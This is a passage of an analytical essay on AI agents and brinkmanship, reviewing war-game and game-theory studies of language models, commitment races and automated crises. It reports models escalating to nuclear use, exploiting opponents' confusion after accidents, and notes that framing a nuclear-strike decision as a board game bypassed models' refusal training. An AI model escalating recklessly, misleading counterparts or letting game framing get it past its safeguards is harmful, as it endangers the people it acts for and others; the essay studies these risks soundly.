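A model that climbed from 575 to 950 therefore raised the risk of catastrophe step by step without choosing catastrophe, as Schelling's climbers do. Claude often chose levels in this range. Payne emphasises that it never went beyond 850, which it reached ten times, and he treats this as a firm line against all-out war. He may be right, since Claude never chose 1000. But with the odds in the table, ten choices of 850 carry about an even chance of at least one accidental all-out war, so Claude avoided one partly by luck. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* makes a similar point about the contrast Payne draws between Claude and GPT-5.2, whose two all-out wars were both accidents. Only Gemini chose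 all-out war.

Another objection in the critique is that accidents only made actions harsher, which biased the results towards escalation. This is a fair complaint about a general study of how models behave, especially since Payne's totals include the accidental actions. It matters less for a test of brinkmanship, which needs a danger that grows with the crisis.

Players' lack of control over the accident rate is a bigger problem for such a test. The game set the rate at 5 per cent if the model rated its own risk of misreading its opponent as low, 10 per cent for medium and 15 per cent for high. Moving up the ladder made an accident deadlier but no more frequent. A player could not put its missiles on a looser alert, hand authority to a local commander or switch on a device like Schelling's black box. It could raise the danger only by acting more violently, whereas Kennedy's blockade raised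 the risk of nuclear war without any nuclear strike.

The opponent also couldn't tell that an accident was unintended. It saw a deliberate attack, so the risk of an accident put little pressure on it. The models could have explained, and Payne's instructions prompted them to consider it, yet no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Several decided to take advantage of the confusion instead. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably. The models knew from their own experience that accidents happened, but they attributed their opponents' accidents to aggression or bad character. A deliberate act by an aggressive opponent calls for a different response from an accident that could happen again to either side.

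The most serious difficulty is that the scoring did not make all-out war a shared disaster. Payne lists four ways for a game to end: one side gains a five-point lead, one side surrenders, time runs out, or both sides choose 1000 on the same turn, which he labels mutual assured destruction. Only the last counted as a catastrophe for both sides, and it seems never to have happened, since he reports a decisive winner in every game. A side that destroyed the other's capital and cities on its own gained territory for choosing the highest rung, and suffered no retaliation after the game ended. An accident that led to all-out war could therefore make one side the winner, whereas in Schelling's rowing boat both passengers drown if the boat tips over.

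It isn't clear how much of this the models knew. They saw words, not numbers, and Payne writes that he had reminded them how devastating all-out war would be. In their reasoning, they often treated such a war as a catastrophe for everyone. In the game against its copy, Claude warned that any further escalation risked catastrophe because the two sides' nuclear forces were evenly matched, and then chose 725. If Claude believed its warning, it was knowingly running a shared risk, however the game was scored. But it may have been playing to win a game whose rules it had partly guessed, in which case its choices show little about how it would behave if the loss were real.

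## Does the escalation come from the models or from the games?

The models in Payne's war games may have been aggressive to begin with, or his rules may have made them so. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to let an AI negotiator control, because a model that was already aggressive will probably be aggressive in other jobs too. If the rules caused the aggression, a war game shows little about how the same model would manage an electricity grid.

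The escalation has several possible explanations. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, in an essay that League and Dawson quote, point to the training text, which they describe as "heavily skewed toward coercive strategies". Strategists have written a great deal about threatening nuclear war and much less about calling one off, so a model trained on their writing would tend to escalate. League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the objectives that designers write into their games. The menu of moves might also matter, since a third of the 30 moves on Payne's ladder were nuclear and a player could take that as a hint to use them. Deadlines can make holding back look like losing. Developers also train their models to be restrained, but to different degrees, and Payne suspected that GPT-5.2's restraint gave way under pressure.

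Several of these explanations could be true at once. The best evidence comes from experiments that change only the model or only one feature of the game.

The early studies did little of this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented nations and found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have replaced those models several times since, but the findings led later researchers to expect escalation.

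### A crisis that stayed peaceful until Red had a goal

League and Dawson also expected escalation. In the war game they described in September 2026, AI players ran two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-disputed border. The players set their own agendas and could make any move they liked, rather than choosing from a fixed list. They avoided war over several turns, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned nuclear.

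League and Dawson suggest that escalation in AI war games depends on the objectives the models are given rather than on their dispositions. They acknowledge that three versions with a few runs each can't settle the question. If the models went nuclear in half of all games, for example, three runs in a row without nuclear use would still happen one time in eight. The comparison with Payne is weaker still, because his games had both stated goals and a fixed menu of options, and League and Dawson don't know which of the two made the difference.

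The result also doesn't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation. A model that had learned a lot about coercive strategy might not use it until someone gave it a goal. In the first two versions, neither side had orders to change anything, so a frozen border could count as an acceptable result. The third objective made a frozen border a failure, which made winning worth more and gave Red something to demand. Brinkmanship requires a demand, so the peaceful versions show little about what these models would do if they were told to get something from an opponent. If objectives are the cause, that is not very reassuring, because owners will nearly always send AI negotiators to get something.

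### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked models for one decision at a time instead of running a war game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. Each of these 76 offered five options: do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed country was making the decision. In some versions, they added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. Including questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, the study collected about 380,000 answers.

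In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of both nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent of its answers, and doing nothing, at 58 per cent. A player picking at random would have given a nuclear answer 40 per cent of the time, so putting nuclear options on a menu does not by itself make models choose them. Drawing attention to those options may make models choose them more often, since the added sentences raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models. But those sentences also raised the stakes, and the design doesn't separate the two effects.

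These rates look very low beside Payne's finding that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figure is per game, and those games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include at least one use. A chance of just over 9 per cent per decision would be enough to reach 95 per cent of games. Decisions in a crisis aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that the rate per decision was several times higher in Payne's games, rather than fifty times higher.

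In the escalation scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different answers, but no pair differed significantly on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. So a model's forcefulness in one kind of decision is a poor guide to its forcefulness in another, even when both concern nuclear weapons.

The country being advised also mattered. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This fits the idea that models draw on their training text and advise North Korea to do what people have written it would do. But a country with weaker conventional forces may also have better reasons to rely on nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, and that their study's design can't show whether they are.

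All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency might be useful to a brinkman because it resembles the roulette wheel in Schelling's black box. An opponent with access to the same model could learn the odds by asking it the same question a thousand times, but could not predict the next answer. The inconsistency would also alarm the model's owner, who could not predict it either.

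### Launching in English, holding back in Japanese

Changing only the language, while keeping the model and the incentives the same, tests the training-text explanation more directly. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision at the end of a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. The first nine rounds were the same for every model. By the end of them, the model's side, Alpha, had armed its nuclear weapons, and the opponent had no nuclear weapons. Launching would destroy the opponent and win the game, with no retaliation. The prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics.

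Touchent varied how much Alpha needed the strike. Alpha was either losing, level, or so far ahead that it would win without the strike. The table shows how often four of the models launched, in 30 runs per condition, first with an English prompt and then with a Japanese one.

| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
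| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

To find out whether reading or reasoning in Japanese made the difference, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, in runs where it was already winning. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. Changing only the language of the prompt made no significant difference. In Japanese, Sonnet also often brought up moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. It did so less often in English, but when it did, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not.

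Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons with their victims, and points to everyday Japanese words for people, pianos and trams that survived the atomic bombs. This is plausible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check the training text, and no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Japanese history also doesn't explain why French prompts stopped Sonnet from launching when it was already winning. Perhaps using any language other than English slightly reduces the influence of game-theory jargon.

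The results are also sensitive to wording that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. With an English prompt and no instruction about language, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the runs in which it was already winning. Telling it to do all its analysis in English raised this to 93 per cent, a change as large as those produced by many of the language switches.

Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic board game because several models, especially Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons. So their developers had trained them to refuse, and calling the decision a game got around that training. Payne's fictional countries may have had the same effect. A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game might refuse to in a real crisis, but somebody might get it to launch them by describing the crisis as a game.

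None of this is brinkmanship, since Alpha risks nothing and the opponent has no chance to concede, but the experiment does help separate the effects of the models from those of the games. When the two sides were level, Opus never launched in English and GPT-5.2 always did, although both read the same words, so the difference must come from the models. But GPT-5.2 seldom went beyond moving its nuclear weapons forward in Payne's games without deadlines, and it chose a nuclear option in less than a quarter of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions. Its behavior must therefore also depend on the game, and any useful description of how aggressive it is has to specify which game it was playing.

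### What a known ending does

Payne changed the story along with the deadline, so he could not isolate the deadline's effect. Chupilkin (2026) isolated it in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* by using a much simpler game. In each period, two players choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for a player is attacking while the other does nothing, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. Every version of the game could last up to ten periods, but Chupilkin told the players this in only one. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played every version 20 times against a copy of itself.

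| Version | Games with an attack | Sonnet's games with an attack | Wars that began in period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 30% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, ten periods announced | 100% | 100% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players, unknown length, with messages | 42.5% | 0% | 33 of 34 |

Sonnet fought no wars when it didn't know when the game would end, but announcing the length led to war in every game. The models' responses often justified attacking by reasoning backward from the last period. In the tenth period there is no future peace to protect, so both sides should attack. Since both expect that, there is no peace to protect in the ninth period either, and the same argument applies to every earlier period.

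This supports the idea that deadlines cause escalation, and explains the effect without relying on GPT-5.2's training. But the argument depends on the payoffs. In Chupilkin's game, a player who expects an attack should attack too, whereas in Chicken, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve. Knowing which round is the last therefore doesn't determine who gives way in Chicken. A deadline in a brinkmanship crisis might still be dangerous, because each side may wait until the end for the other to yield, but it wouldn't make war inevitable as it does in Chupilkin's game.

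### How models play Chicken

Models that attack readily in games like Chupilkin's are often much more careful in Chicken. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each with the payoffs of a classic game. They scored each model on how often its choices maximised the two sides' total welfare. The average was 0.47 across 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas and 0.77 across 379 games of Chicken. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18 in the Prisoner's Dilemmas and 0.91 in Chicken, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.08 and 0.87. GPT-5.2 scored 0.91 in Chicken, close to the best.

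A high score in Chicken mostly means that the models avoided the crash. It doesn't mean that a model always swerves, because total welfare is often just as high when one side concedes and the other wins. Not all the models avoided the crash, as Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.54 and Qwen3 8B only 0.36.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including ordinary Chicken and a version with a costlier collision. Cooperation rates in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in risk-taking. The paper's index of risk-taking, based on how often a model takes the risky option in the Chicken games, was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, so most models nearly always swerved.

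Affonso thinks this caution may come from training that penalises extreme outputs, and attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to each company's training. He can't test either explanation from outside the companies. The differences aren't stable: cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while it rose among Google's models. The evidence on the most capable models he tested is limited, because they played each fixed opponent only once per game and never played one another.

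His battery also included the Nash demand game, which is closer to bargaining. Two players each demand a share of 100 tokens at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 per cent, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models played each other, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent and had little to do with how cooperative a model was elsewhere. A negotiator that reliably asks for 40 per cent avoids disaster, but an opponent that has studied it can take 60.

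Among smaller models, daring varies even within one family. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in single rounds of Chicken. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96 per cent of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did. These versions presumably learned from similar text, so training text full of coercive strategy can't fully explain the daring.

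Recklessness didn't lead to higher scores, either. The reckless Granite scored 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, the lowest of the ten, and the two cautious versions scored highest, at 87.5 and 87.3. If 0 stands for a collision and 100 for winning alone, as the scaling implies, the reckless version crashed in roughly 30 per cent of its rounds. To beat the other versions, it would have had to crash in fewer than about one round in eight. Each round was separate, though, so it couldn't build a reputation that might intimidate opponents.

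### Does a costlier crash make models yield?

If models calculate their risks, a worse collision should make them yield sooner, because it lowers their critical risk, the highest chance of collision they would accept rather than yield. Cobben and colleagues found some evidence of this. Most of their models were more careful in Chicken, where mutual defiance is the worst outcome for both players, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the Chicken scenarios also had different stories, and the score counted different outcomes as successes in the two games.

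Affonso used two versions of Chicken that could have provided a cleaner test. He describes the high-stakes version as a check on whether higher stakes affect risk-taking, but doesn't report separate results for the two versions. If most models already swerve more than nine times out of ten, higher stakes may not have made them much more cautious.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the stakes in a Prisoner's Dilemma by multiplying all the penalties by the same number. Models tended to defect more when the penalties were a tenth of their normal size, but raising them above normal made little further difference. Mistral Large instead defected more as the penalties grew. A player that simply calculates should behave the same at every scale, because scaling the prize and the loss together leaves the critical risk unchanged. The models seem to have reacted to the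 size of the numbers, which is different from weighing a worse disaster against the same prize.

The penalty for a crash is also very small in many of these experiments. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) uses Snowdrift, a game that ranks the outcomes in the same order as Chicken. A player scores 5 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone, and 0 for a crash. Going straight is therefore the better choice unless the other player is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. In the version of Chicken with a loss of 1,000 for a crash, the threshold was one in a thousand. Bold play when a crash scores only one point less than swerving alone is almost no evidence of how a model would act if the shared risk were a blackout.

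The published Chicken experiments don't yet show that models yield more as the disaster gets worse. The best current models probably do, since some of them follow expected values closely in simple gambles.

### Do messages change play?

Lorè and colleagues tested whether talking would make models steadier. They used four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each pair played ten rounds. In half of the games, the players exchanged one-sentence messages before each choice. Sending a message carried no penalty and did not commit a player to any choice.

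Without messages, two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, changed their move almost every round. The two copies usually switched together, so in Snowdrift they would both show restraint in one round and collide in the next. Messages reduced this switching in Snowdrift by an average of 51.6 percentage points across the four models. Messages also made mutual cooperation more common and raised average payoffs in all four games studied. The collisions were clearly not attempts to win anything, and much larger models may not have this problem.

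In Chupilkin's game, letting players send messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent, which he attributes to signalling and reciprocity. But players could read a message only in the period after it was sent. Wars that began in period 1 fell from 51 to 33, and all wars fell from 52 to 34, so the whole drop came before anyone had read a message and can't have been caused by the messages' content. The models may have attacked less because they expected to be able to talk later, or because a prompt that mentions communication makes cooperation seem appropriate.

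Messages may still have helped to keep the peace once it had lasted through the first period. One copy of GPT-5 proposed that any player who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, and another told its opponent, "I'm attacking now."

Models can make threats as well as promises. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) includes a sample conversation from a three-player game of Chicken. After one player had repeatedly gone straight, another warned that it and the third player would both go straight too unless the first committed to leaving. This is only one example, and the player threatened a definite action rather than a risk of disaster.

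### Letting an agent set the risk

In all of these games, the rules determine how dangerous a player's action is, whereas in brinkmanship the player chooses how much danger to create. A short search of the literature found no experiment in which a language model sets the probability of a disaster that would harm both sides.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) comes nearest to brinkmanship. Its players race to develop AI and choose between safe and unsafe moves. Unsafe moves bring faster progress but raise the chance that the winner suffers a setback, so players have some control over the risk. In theory, players should always move unsafely when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, start unsafely and then copy the opponent at 60 per cent, and start safely and then copy at 90 per cent. But the setback hits only the winner, or winners in a tie. A player who is falling behind has no reason to fear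 it, and nobody can use it to make a rival give way.

A direct test could use the grid dispute. Agent A picks a probability of blackout between 0 and 10 per cent, and agent B sees it. B can then discharge its batteries or refuse. If B refuses, the blackout happens with the probability that A chose. B's critical risk is 5 per cent, so a skilled brinkman that knew B's costs would choose slightly more than that. If the blackout cost each owner 20 million dollars instead of 10 million, B's critical risk would fall to 2.5 per cent, and the brinkman would lower its choice to slightly more than 2.5 per cent.

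Two more versions of the game would help distinguish brinkmanship from recklessness. In one, B couldn't see the number, so A would have nothing to gain from setting it above zero. In the other, the game would continue after B had paid, so A should bring the risk back down. An agent that kept the number high in either case would be merely reckless. Running the game with and without an instruction to win, and with a menu of numbers or a free choice, would also separate two of the explanations that League and Dawson could not.

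The experiment would probably be cheap. Affonso's 51,906 trials cost 1,950 dollars in total.

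## What happens when every party is a machine?

A steady machine has an advantage over a nervous person. If a nervous person controls B's batteries in the grid dispute, agent A only has to hold out until that person gives in. But B's owner can buy a steady machine too, and then A loses its advantage.

To make the two sides equal, suppose discharging the batteries costs either owner 1 million dollars and a blackout still costs each of them 10 million. Each owner's critical risk is then 10 per cent.

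### Two agents that both wait

If both agents follow the same fixed rule of holding out until the total risk reaches 10 per cent and then paying, they reach the limit together and neither ever wins anything. On average, each owner is 900,000 dollars worse off than if its agent had paid at the start.

An agent can avoid this by being unpredictable about when it will give way. Game theorists call this contest a war of attrition. Waiting another moment is worthwhile if the chance that the other side gives way in that moment, multiplied by v, is greater than the chance of a blackout multiplied by c. With v = 10 and c = 90, waiting and paying are equally good when the other side is nine times as likely to give way as a blackout is to happen. If both agents give way at that rate, A pays in 9 contests out of 19, B in another 9, and one ends in a blackout. The chance of disaster is v / (v + 2c),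 or about 5.3 per cent. Making each minute more dangerous doesn't change this figure, because both agents then give way sooner.

On average, each owner does no better or worse than if its agent had paid at once, because the savings when the neighbour pays exactly offset the losses from blackouts. If the agents had tossed a coin at the start to decide who pays, each owner would have saved 500,000 dollars on average, with no risk of a blackout.

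Another stable outcome would be for one agent always to hold out and the other always to give in immediately. But when the agents are identical, the payoffs don't determine which one should give in.

### When the opponent is a copy

Copies of one model may find it easier to settle this. They need a difference between their positions that both can see, and a rule that turns it into a decision. For example, the power station might have failed on A's side of the border, and both copies might think that the side with the fault should pay. Copies that learned from the same text will probably find the same rule natural. But each must also know that the other is a copy looking at the same facts, and their owners must not have told them to ignore such rules.

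Both copies could instead stand firm if nothing distinguishes their positions and each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. A expects B to be prudent and concede, so A holds out. B is the same model and reasons the same way about A, so both hold out and cause the blackout.

A copy that expects its opponent to mirror its choice has a reason to pay, because holding out would then mean a blackout. Both copies pay, which is safe but wastes a million dollars. They can do slightly better by leaving the choice partly to chance. If both sides decide once, at the same moment, two unrelated agents are in equilibrium when each holds out 10 per cent of the time, with a 1 per cent chance of a blackout and an average cost to each owner of 1 million dollars. Copies that choose the best probability for both of them hold out only 5 per cent of the time, which cuts the chance of a blackout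 to one in 400 and the average cost to 975,000 dollars. However, the copies have to draw separate random numbers, because if their random-number generators start from the same value, they will always make the same choice and the chance of a blackout will be 5 per cent.

Thinking alike therefore saves 25,000 dollars in this example, much less than the 500,000 dollars saved by agreeing on who pays. Copies may not think much alike anyway, because the models Jensen and colleagues tested often answered the same question differently. When Payne had models play against themselves, GPT-5.2's games ended in restraint and Claude's in escalation.

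### The race to commit first

An agent can also break the tie by binding itself before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could lead agents to commit too soon, with disastrous results. He considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. When two of them meet, whichever commits first can largely control what the other does.

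Which agent counts as committing "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If A binds itself on Tuesday and B, having heard nothing, does the same on Wednesday, A gains nothing by having committed earlier.

In the grid dispute, an agent may be unable to see whether its neighbour has already committed to holding out. Making the same commitment is then worthwhile only if the chance that the neighbour has done so is below the agent's critical risk, 10 per cent. That should discourage agents from racing to commit if each expects the other to race. But each may underestimate how quickly the other will commit, and checking takes time. In DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before seeing that the other has done so.

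The longer verification takes, the more likely both agents are to commit before either knows about the other's commitment. Suppose each agent commits at a random moment within an hour. If verification takes six minutes, both will commit unaware of each other 19 per cent of the time. If it takes six seconds, this happens about 0.3 per cent of the time. A race to commit first increases the risk because the moments are no longer random. If both agents commit in the first minute and verification takes six minutes, it happens every time.

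Agents can also come into conflict while trying to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AIs each resolve to resist and punish bullying, but they define bullying using different standard solutions to bargaining problems. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the agents are dividing 100 units of power, and A could use all of it but B could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of what each could use. If A insists on 67 and B on 50, each sees the other as a bully, and in Kokotajlo's story the two end up locked into all-out war.

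One objection is that agents clever enough to bind themselves would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the group would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each agent gains by committing sooner, so they may act before they are wise enough. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. He answers that software could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, that others would find such a commitment easier to believe, and that some AIs would be harder to retaliate against.

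Those answers depend on future agents being able to prove what they have committed to, which is currently very difficult. An agent that binds itself without proof risks a collision and gains no advantage from committing first. The argument also applies less to agents that refuse threats on principle or care about who created a crisis. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but "weakly held", and says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

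### A model from 2026

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes a more flexible contest between two agents, Alice and Bob. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. The model builds on games between programs that read each other, but the agents can choose their programs at different times, and each can choose its program in stages.

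The model has two stages, separated by T, the time when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, an agent can bind itself to some limits, such as never accepting less than half, while leaving the rest of its program undecided. It can open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. It can also prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to commit.

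After T, the agents bargain. Each program specifies a demand and what it will do if the agents fail to agree. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob for 70, both carry out their fallback plans, which may mean leaving the resource alone or fighting over it.

DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. The model has no other agents, and so no role for reputation, and it leaves out the choices of the agents' developers. Full credibility removes the problem Schelling set out to solve, and the lack of private information removes the uncertainty about resolve that causes crises in Powell's models. Disaster is still possible because, before T, neither agent knows everything the other has committed to.

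The main conclusion so far is that the agents need not reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each program is the best reply to the other. Agents in the model don't have to maximise their average payoff, share a theory of how to decide, or predict each other correctly. Each may therefore choose a program that makes sense given what it expects, and the two programs may still lead to a fight. DiGiovanni has left other implications for later work, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a further post in draft.

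The model doesn't estimate how likely a disaster is or include a risk that rises while the agents wait. An agent could add a risk through its fallback plan, for instance by committing to a 6 per cent chance of a blackout if the other refuses. This would combine Schelling's smaller threat with the danger of a commitment race.

### Ways out of the race

A conditional commitment lets an agent be firm with some opponents and not others. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. Two agents running this program should settle on half each, but Alice would still fight an agent that insisted on 60 per cent.

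DiGiovanni's research agenda is to find conditions that would also prevent that fight. A "safe Pareto improvement" is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two agents could bargain as before but agree that, if they fail, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. A simulated blackout has no winner, so the grid agents would need a different fallback, such as both discharging their batteries. Another version is to give an agent a substitute goal for others to threaten.

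This fallback resembles a result that Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton summarise in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. If agents are sufficiently transparent to each other, there are strategies that each agent plausibly has its own reason to adopt, and that guarantee each agent an outcome at least as good as the agreement it likes least. For agent A, that agreement is paying.

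But if failing to agree costs no more than paying, both agents have a reason always to hold out, and both always end up paying. A can prevent this by offering the fallback only if B demands no more than it would have demanded without the fallback. A then has to verify how B would have behaved in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni lists this among the assumptions that need more work, and notes that agents might also insist on different fallbacks.

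Waiting to learn more is simpler but also has risks. B gains from committing early only if A will find out and adjust. A can therefore stop receiving information until it is ready to commit, and show B that it has done so. But if B does the same, both may commit without knowing what the other has done. The agents could also agree that commitments become binding only after a delay, during which each can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This would have let the agents see the two demands for 60 per cent before they became final, but each might then wait for the other to withdraw.

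A shared norm, such as letting the agent with the cheaper batteries pay, would settle many disputes before they became dangerous. Agents that disagree slightly about the norm can still usually reach a deal if they punish departures from it only some of the time. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 dollars, and one thinks 5 each is fair but the other demands 6. If the first accepts that demand slightly less than five times in six, the second gets slightly less than 5 dollars on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more. Losing the 10 dollars about one time in six is tolerable, but a blackout that often might not be.

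Today's models may not find these solutions unaided. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported anecdotal evidence that current models seemed mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material. The Center has since published initial tests of whether models make commitments that rule out such improvements.

### Machine speed

Speed makes a crisis more dangerous when each move adds its own risk. Suppose every refused offer carries a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster. Agents that refuse one offer a second would run a total risk of about 30 per cent in an hour, while diplomats who refuse ten a day would take nearly a year to reach it. If the danger comes instead from a power grid's slowly falling frequency, agents that exchange offers in milliseconds can try thousands before a blackout becomes likely.

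The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how quickly automated systems can cause damage that none of their owners wanted. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied it in *The Flash Crash* using records of individual trades. At 2:32 in the afternoon, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts that track the American stock market, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Trading volume soared, so the program's sales target rose too. The contracts fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

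According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, didn't cause the crash but made it worse by getting ahead of slower traders. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), one of the regulators, says there was "no one culprit". In 2015, American prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with fraud and market manipulation, according to Encyclopedia.pub. The charges included spoofing (misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel) just before the crash.

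None of this was brinkmanship. The selling program responded to others' trading volume but made no demands of them. Spoofing is closer to a bluff, because it deceives other traders rather than threatening them with a crash. The episode is better evidence of how a shared risk arises than of how negotiators exploit one. Several programs with ordinary aims can make a market dangerous within minutes, and a very short pause can sometimes stop the fall.

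In a wargame that RAND described in 2020, players deliberately signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. The game imagined a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies had many autonomous weapons. In one example from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise near disputed islands, and China simply watched. Handing decisions to machines can create a threat that leaves something to chance, but a defensive system adds little danger for an opponent that fires no missiles.

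China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans and failed. China moved on to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleet, the fleet withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

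RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. The game also suggests that unmanned weapons make the early steps of a conflict seem to risk little. But it was a single game, and its players were people imagining how they would use future machines. It shows that people might use autonomy to signal resolve, but not that machines would choose to run a shared risk or that doing so would win concessions.

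In a real conflict, governments that fear the other side's speed might give up control before anyone attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how countries that fear a very quick defeat might launch nuclear weapons on warning of an attack, or authorise subordinates to launch them. It also gives reasons to doubt this, since leaders dislike limiting their own options and armed forces want systems that work. States confident that they could retaliate after a first strike have less reason to take such risks.

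### More than two parties

Risks that look small to each agent can add up across agents as well as over time. If three agents each create an independent 3 per cent risk of a blackout, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7 per cent. With ten agents, it is about 26 per cent. The combined risk would be lower if the individual risks overlapped, for example because all the agents relied on the same faulty sensor.

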